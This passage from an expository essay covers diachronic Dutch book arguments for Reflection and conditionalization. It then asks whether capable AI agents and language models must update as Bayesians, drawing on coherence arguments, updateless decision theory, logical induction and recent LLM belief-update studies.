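The Shangri-La case is harder to dismiss than the spaghetti case, because you forget nothing and your doubt on arrival seems the right response to what you know about the monks. But conditionalization never lowers a credence of 1, so your doubt violates it. Old evidence loses its weight here for an apparently good reason, although the reason depends on a threat to your memory and not on a new way of assessing evidence.

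Briggs adds a case that is closer to the complaint about rigidity. You are considering a doctorate at a university whose professors think people may choose what to believe, and you expect that studying there would give you credence 0.9 that God exists. You can disregard that future credence if you think the education would corrupt your standards, but Briggs thinks you should defer to it if you think the education would teach you to notice evidence you currently miss. Briggs allows this only if the education would not lead you to question conditionalization itself, a possibility that Bacchus and colleagues want to leave open.

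### Christensen's married couple

If Reflection is false, van Fraassen's betting argument for it fails, and the betting argument for conditionalization may fail for the same reason. Christensen offered a diagnosis in *Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs* (1991), where he compared a person at two times with a married couple at one time.

Suppose, with stakes chosen here for illustration, that a wife has credence 0.7 in rain and her husband has credence 0.4. A bookie sells her a $1 ticket on rain for 70 cents and buys an identical ticket from him for 40 cents. Together, the couple loses 30 cents whether or not it rains. The loss shows only that their credences differ, not that either spouse is irrational or that spouses ought to agree about the weather.

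Christensen concluded that a betting loss shows nothing unless there is already some reason why the two sets of beliefs ought to agree. There is such a reason for beliefs that one person holds at one time. The two-day argument was supposed to settle whether there is also one for beliefs held at different times, so it can't assume that there is. Someone who changes their mind from one day to the next has not contradicted themselves.

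Briggs replies that people need some coherence over time to reason and plan. Your earlier and later selves should cohere better than two strangers do, and you should not adopt policies for changing your mind that seem senseless to you now. This is plausible, but, like Lewis's charge of contradictory opinions, it applies best to people who plan their changes of mind, because they hold the plan and their present credences at the same time. An agent who reconsiders after seeing the barometer is more like the couple. Briggs's reply also does not show that planning requires exactly conditionalization, which is why the accuracy arguments matter.

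### Keeping one argument and dropping the other

Briggs also tries to explain why the bets against people who violate Reflection are less damaging than those against people who violate conditionalization. Briggs starts with a restricted principle, Qualified Reflection, on which you should defer to your future credences if you are certain that you will conditionalize and that what you learn will be true. Given some idealizing assumptions, this principle follows from the probability axioms. In the barometer example, suppose the agent will conditionalize and will have credence 0.8 in rain only if the barometer falls. Learning that their future credence will be 0.8 is then equivalent to learning that the barometer will fall, and their credence in rain given a fall is already 0.8.

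When you are not certain that you will conditionalize, you should correct for the error you expect. In Maher's example of the persuasive Persi, you will become certain of heads if he says the coin will land heads. Briggs puts the chance that he knows at 90 percent, that he guesses correctly at 5 percent, and that he guesses wrongly at 5 percent. So your credence in heads, given that you will later be certain of it, should be 0.95. This correction, which Briggs calls Distorted Reflection, holds for any coherent credences. It organizes the calculation, but you still have to estimate how far your future self will go wrong.

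People who violate Reflection therefore suspect that they will fail to conditionalize. Briggs calls this self-doubt and distinguishes it from incoherence. A person who believes both a claim and its negation is incoherent, since those beliefs can't both be true. But it is possible to hold such a pair of beliefs, so believing that you do is not itself incoherent, even if you are mistaken.

To separate the two, Briggs proposes a test. Take the bets the agent actually makes, and ask whether those same bets would lose in every possible situation, including situations in which the agent would have bet differently. Suppose there is an even chance that you will forget the spaghetti. The bookie sells you three tickets tonight:

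1. $1 if you forget and dinner was spaghetti, for $0.495.
2. $0.99 if you do not forget, for $0.495.
3. $0.89 if you forget, for $0.445.

If you forget, the bookie will also buy a $1 bet on spaghetti from you for 10 cents. You lose 44.5 cents either way. But suppose you do not forget, so the last trade never takes place. The three tickets you hold would have made you 45.5 cents if you had forgotten, provided dinner was spaghetti. Your actual bets do not lose in every possible situation, so you count as self-doubting under the test.

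By contrast, the test classes the barometer agent as incoherent. If the barometer stays up, the agent learns that it has. Briggs follows Lewis in assuming that agents cannot be mistaken about their evidence, and so counts only situations in which the barometer stays up. The agent's bets lose in all of these, and they also lose in all the situations that count if the barometer falls.

Anna Mahtani (2012), in *Diachronic Dutch Books*, objects that this difference depends on what the agent happens to learn. Suppose that next year someone offers you a bet on the spaghetti, and you learn from your reaction that your credence is not 0.1. This is now part of your evidence, so the situations in which you forgot no longer count. Your bets lose in all the remaining situations, so you are incoherent by Briggs's test. But the only change is that you know your own mind better, and it is hard to see how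 that could make you incoherent.

Briggs accepted this result in correspondence with Mahtani, arguing that a true conditionalizer must be certain of conditionalizing and not merely do so by luck. Mahtani thinks this requirement is too strict. She imagines a spectator at a chess game who hears from a reliable expert that one player can force checkmate in two moves. The spectator works quickly through the possibilities and correctly identifies the player, but is not quite certain of having reasoned well. It would be unreasonable to call this person incoherent. Mahtani concludes that the two betting arguments either both succeed or both fail, and she suspects that both fail.

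Mahtani later proposed a different test in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, on which an agent is incoherent only if they would accept bets that lose under every interpretation of the claims involved. This follows a standard account of logical inconsistency, on which "P and not P" is false whatever P means. The bets used to argue for the probability axioms pass the test, but those for Reflection fail. She leaves open whether there is a successful argument for conditionalization.

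Rescorla gives a stronger reason for treating the two principles differently. He argues that the bets for Reflection guarantee a loss only under dubious assumptions about the agent's infallibility. Without those assumptions, someone who has coherent credences and conditionalizes is not open to a sure loss even if they violate Reflection, while someone who follows any other updating rule still is. So a person can accept Lewis's theorem without accepting van Fraassen's principle, and the spaghetti case no longer discredits every two-day bet. Christensen's challenge remains, because his married couple are also sure to lose money, though neither has done anything irrational.

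## Must capable AI agents update as Bayesians?

Some writers on AI safety use betting arguments like Lewis's to predict how very capable AI systems will behave. Because they are predicting behavior and not setting a standard of rationality, they can expect an advanced AI agent to follow the rule of conditionalization even if they grant that a reasonable person may break it.

### The coherence argument

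In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that goal-seeking systems will come to represent their goals as utility functions and approximate the rational agent of economics, unless their designers explicitly counteract the tendency. His reason, given in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), was that a system will try to remove any irrationality it finds in itself, because doing so serves its goals better.

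In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) bases the argument on dominated strategies, which do worse than some available alternative whatever happens. Suppose you prefer onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. You pay a penny to swap a mushroom slice for pineapple, then accept a free swap to onion and another back to mushroom. You end up with the slice you started with and one penny less.

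Incoherent credences lead to similar losses, as the one-day Dutch books show. Yudkowsky concludes that if we cannot catch a powerful machine harming itself in these ways, it will look to us at least approximately as if it assigns probabilities and maximizes expected utility. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Yudkowsky agrees with the 1990 paper that it is unwise to buy and sell bets at a single price. He treats Dutch books as shorthand for a longer argument, which assumes only that the agent prefers more of what it wants to less.

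The coherence argument combines three claims about capable agents:

1. Their credences at any one time are coherent.
2. They change their credences by conditionalization.
3. They choose the act with the highest expected utility.

Bacchus and colleagues dispute arguments for the first two and do not discuss preferences. Neither Yudkowsky's essay nor the best-known reply to it, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, mentions their paper, but the two debates share premises about bets and sure losses.

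An agent can satisfy the first two claims and not the third. In an example Yudkowsky adapts from the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 percent chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million. No utility function fits both preferences. Now suppose a fair coin decides whether such a person gets nothing or gets one of the first two options. A switch selects the option, and it starts on the certain $1 million. Before the toss, they pay a penny to move the switch to the 90 percent chance of $5 million. If they win the toss, they pay another penny to move it back. They have wasted one or two pennies, although their credences were coherent and they conditionalized correctly on the coin.

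Yudkowsky's Dutch book for conditional probability, like de Finetti's, involves only bets made at one time, so he relies on the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem to justify updating. In the theorem's simplest form, a policy for choosing acts in response to observations is dominated unless it maximizes expected utility for some starting set of probabilities.

The word "some" makes this a weak argument for conditionalization. If the barometer agent makes all their choices after seeing the barometer, they act just like a conditionalizer who started with a conditional probability of 0.6. Their policy is not dominated, and the theorem gives no reason to object that they actually started with a different conditional probability.

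### Choosing a plan in advance

A better argument for updating uses the agent's own starting credences. The philosopher Peter Brown published a version in 1976. Imagine an agent choosing a complete plan before the evidence arrives, with one act for each thing it might learn. If it will learn either E or not-E, the expected value of the plan is

Before the agent learns whether E is true, the expected payoff of its plan is P(E) × (expected payoff of the act planned for E, using P(·|E)) + P(not-E) × (expected payoff of the act planned for not-E, using P(·|not-E)).

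Each act appears in only one term, so the agent can choose each one separately. The best act to plan for E is the one that has the highest expected utility under P(·|E), which is the act a conditionalizer would choose after learning E.

In the barometer example, P(E) is 0.5 and P(A|E) is 0.8. Suppose that if the barometer falls, someone will offer the agent either side of a $1 bet on rain at 70 cents. The planner decides to buy, which by the starting credences is worth 0.5 × (0.80 − 0.70), or 5 cents. An agent whose credence in rain has moved to 0.6 will sell instead, which by the same starting credences is worth 0.5 × (0.70 − 0.80), or minus 5 cents.

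At that price, a planned credence of 0.75 would do as well as 0.8. But an agent seldom knows what prices it will face. If every price from $0 to $1 is equally likely, an agent that plans to hold 0.6 loses an average of 2 cents (0.5 × 0.2²) compared with one that plans to hold 0.8. The squared gap between the credences also appeared in the comparison of Brier scores.

The argument works without a bookie or anyone else trying to exploit the agent. Suppose a warehouse robot can spend 70 cents to cover goods that rain would damage by $1. After the barometer falls, its credence in rain is 0.6, so it leaves the goods uncovered. But its starting credence in rain, given a falling barometer, was above 0.7. By that credence, leaving the goods uncovered has a higher expected cost than covering them.

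This gives a designer a strong reason to build an agent that conditionalizes, and it gives an agent that can rewrite itself a strong reason to adopt the rule before the evidence comes in. It has less force against an agent that has already changed its mind. A designer also has a reason not to make the rule absolute if they expect the agent to think of hypotheses that its starting credences left out.

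### When one branch affects another

The planning argument assumes that payoffs after E do not depend on what the agent would do if E were false. In 2009 Vladimir Nesov described a case, counterfactual mugging, where this assumption fails. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If the coin lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000 only if it predicted that the agent would have paid after tails.

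Before the toss, a plan to pay $100 after tails is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950. After tails, an agent that conditionalizes is certain that it won't get the $10,000, so it expects paying to lose it $100 and refuses. The predictor would have foreseen this and paid it nothing after heads. The agent can't choose its acts separately here, because its planned response to tails affects its payoff after heads.

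Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed updateless decision theory the same year. An updateless agent chooses the whole plan that does best by its starting credences and follows it, without updating those credences to decide what to do, so it pays the $100. In the barometer case, where the branches don't interact, it buys the bet on rain at 70 cents, just as a conditionalizer would.

An updateless agent can therefore have coherent credences and maximize expected utility without using conditionalization to make decisions. It could still conditionalize its beliefs and be certain that the coin landed tails, but the planning argument would not give it a reason to, because that argument supports conditionalizing only as a way of choosing good acts. Predictors are also more realistic for software than for people, since anyone with a copy of a program can run it to see how it would respond to events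 that never happen.

### Avoiding exploitation by other means

The coherence argument needs a theorem showing that any agent that does not act as an expected utility maximizer is liable to choose dominated strategies. Thornley (2023) argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that no such theorem exists. The Dutch books for the probability axioms and for conditionalization constrain credences but not preferences. The complete class theorem concerns choices, but it assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

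Thornley thinks agents may have gaps in their preferences. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may prefer neither. If they were indifferent, they would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album, but they may not. Such a person might trade the egg and the dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar. They can avoid this by never choosing anything they like less than an option they have already turned down. Thornley shows that this policy never requires them to act against a preference if they know what trades are coming, can reason ahead, and have transitive strict preferences.

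A commenter replied that all theorems have conditions, and that one can state the complete class theorem for agents with complete and transitive preferences. Thornley agreed. The remaining dispute is whether capable agents will have complete preferences, which the theorem does not settle.

A similar policy is less attractive for an agent that has exact credences and does not conditionalize. After buying Lewis's three tickets, the barometer agent could refuse to sell the bet on rain on the second day, because selling would guarantee a loss. If the bookie offers 60 cents, refusing costs the agent nothing by its new credence, but at 61 cents it has to turn down a trade it thinks is worth a cent.

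Kyburg's intervals give an agent more freedom to refuse trades that would together lose money. The agent whose interval for rain drops from 0.7–0.9 to 0.55–0.75 after a fall might pay 80 cents for the refundable ticket today and sell a plain ticket for 65 cents after the fall, losing 15 cents. Both prices lie inside the intervals, so its opinion didn't favor making or refusing either trade. After making the first trade, it can remember it and decline the second without acting against its own opinion.

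An agent may also never meet a bookie able to exploit it. The bookie has to know the agent's plan, have something the agent wants and be able to offer it the right trades. Foresight can also help the agent, although Skyrms showed that refusing the first bets may still leave it with an expected loss. These points weaken the Dutch strategy as a prediction about AI more than they weaken the planning argument, which applies whenever an agent has to act on uncertain evidence.

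Another difficulty is that an agent that seems exploited may be getting what it wants. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a traveler who pays an airline to leave home and come back. The traveler ends up back where they started with less money, but they wanted the trip. Any sequence of behavior maximizes expected utility for an agent that values exactly that sequence. AI Impacts still thinks coherence arguments make goal-directed behavior more likely, but notes in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* that they apply only to agents with preferences that their choices could frustrate.

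### Changing one's mind by thinking

Abram Demski (2020), in *Radical Probabilism*, shares van Fraassen's view that the betting argument applies only to agents who know how they will update. Demski draws on the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who denied that learning always makes some proposition certain. If you see the barometer in poor light, your credence that it has fallen might rise only to 0.9. Suppose your credence in rain is 0.8 if it has fallen and 0.2 if it hasn't. Jeffrey's rule keeps these conditional credences fixed, so your new credence in rain is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.74. Jeffrey thought that the conditional credences could reasonably change too, provided the agent had not planned the change.

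Demski argues that this is relevant to AI even though a program follows a fixed rule, because an agent may have to run the computation to find out what the rule will produce. Like Maher's person working out a square root, it can then change its credence without new evidence.

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues gave a formal account of such agents in *Logical Induction* (2016). Their algorithm assigns prices to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes and as a separate process proves theorems. Until it can calculate some distant digit of pi, it might assign a price of about 10 cents to the claim that the digit is 7. A strictly coherent credence in that claim would have to be 0 or 1, since logic already settles the digit.

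The algorithm meets a different betting standard. No trader whose strategy a computer can calculate reasonably quickly can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the algorithm's prices converge and are coherent in the limit, although they may be incoherent on any given day. The algorithm is far too slow to use in practice, but it shows that a reasoner can resist exploitation in the long run without satisfying either of the first two claims at every moment. The restriction on the traders' computing power matters because a bookie with much more computing power than the agent could work out the agent's next prices before the agent does.

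Demski also describes how conditionalizing can go wrong when all of an agent's hypotheses are false. Suppose the agent thinks a coin lands heads either two-thirds of the time or one-third of the time, and gives each hypothesis credence 1/2. If the coin is actually fair, then with probability 1 the numbers of heads and tails will be equal infinitely often. Each time, the agent's credences return to 1/2, and the next toss moves them to 2/3 and 1/3. Its credences never settle, because it gives each new toss as much weight as the last.

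A defender of conditionalization can reply that the agent was certain the coin was not fair, or that it should have started with more hypotheses. Adding a hypothesis for every possible bias solves this case, but not the case of a coin that lands in ever longer runs of heads and tails. Demski leaves open whether some general set of starting credences would solve the problem. Until someone finds a set that a real machine can use, an agent smaller than the world it tries to predict has a reason to revise how much weight it gives to evidence, as Bacchus and colleagues thought people should be free to do.

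### How language models update

If an agent's choices can fit many combinations of credences and utilities, we need another way to find out what it believes in order to test whether it conditionalizes. In a note to the 1990 paper, Bacchus and colleagues imagine a meter for a robot's credences. A language model has something similar, because it assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. It is less clear whether these probabilities are beliefs that guide its actions.

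Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, used these probabilities as credences. In one example, they measured how likely a model was to name Shakespeare or Jane Austen as a favorite author, before and after the text mentioned a preference for "social observers". They also measured how likely the model was to produce that phrase after each writer's name. By Bayes's theorem, these last two probabilities determine how far the odds between Shakespeare and Austen should move.

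Across 6,460 such cases, the correlation between the expected and actual changes ranged from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a version of Qwen 2.5 with about 15 billion parameters. Larger models generally did better, but all of them changed their credences too little. Even that Qwen model's changes, measured in log odds, were on average only about 0.48 times as large as they should have been. At that rate, evidence that should raise a credence from 0.5 to 0.8 would raise it only to about 0.66. Imran and colleagues suspect that the changes were too small partly because their pieces of evidence were much less probable as text than the authors' names. They tested only models without further training to follow instructions, and all were small by current standards.

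More capable systems do much better on problems with a definite answer. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) built a test called ProteinWorld, in which a model has to identify an invented protein from a series of experiments. They gave the model starting probabilities for the possible classes of protein and compared its later credences with those of a program that conditionalizes. They also used Dutch books to check whether models' forecasts of real events were coherent, both within one conversation and across separate ones.

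Filbry and colleagues found that models generally violate Bayes's rule when they answer without first working through the problem. Modern reasoning models, which do work through it, calculated the exact probabilities in the simpler problems and stayed consistent over ten or more pieces of evidence. When they could also write and run code, they closely approximated answers that have no exact formula. These systems can conditionalize when the problem supplies the starting probabilities and the meaning of the evidence. Bacchus and colleagues are concerned with cases where one or both are unsettled.

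Models may also stop updating as Bayesians over time. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applied the correlation measure to models playing games with hidden information, and found that their updating was roughly Bayesian at first but deteriorated over long interactions. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes earlier experiments on a condition much like Reflection, applied to a learner's predictions. Modern language models violated it even in simple statistical problems.

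Van Fraassen's agent can escape the bookie by having no plan for updating, but this is harder for a language model. Its fixed parameters determine how probable each response is after any text, which amounts to an updating rule even if the model cannot describe it. A bookie with a copy of the model could estimate the rule by running the copy many times.
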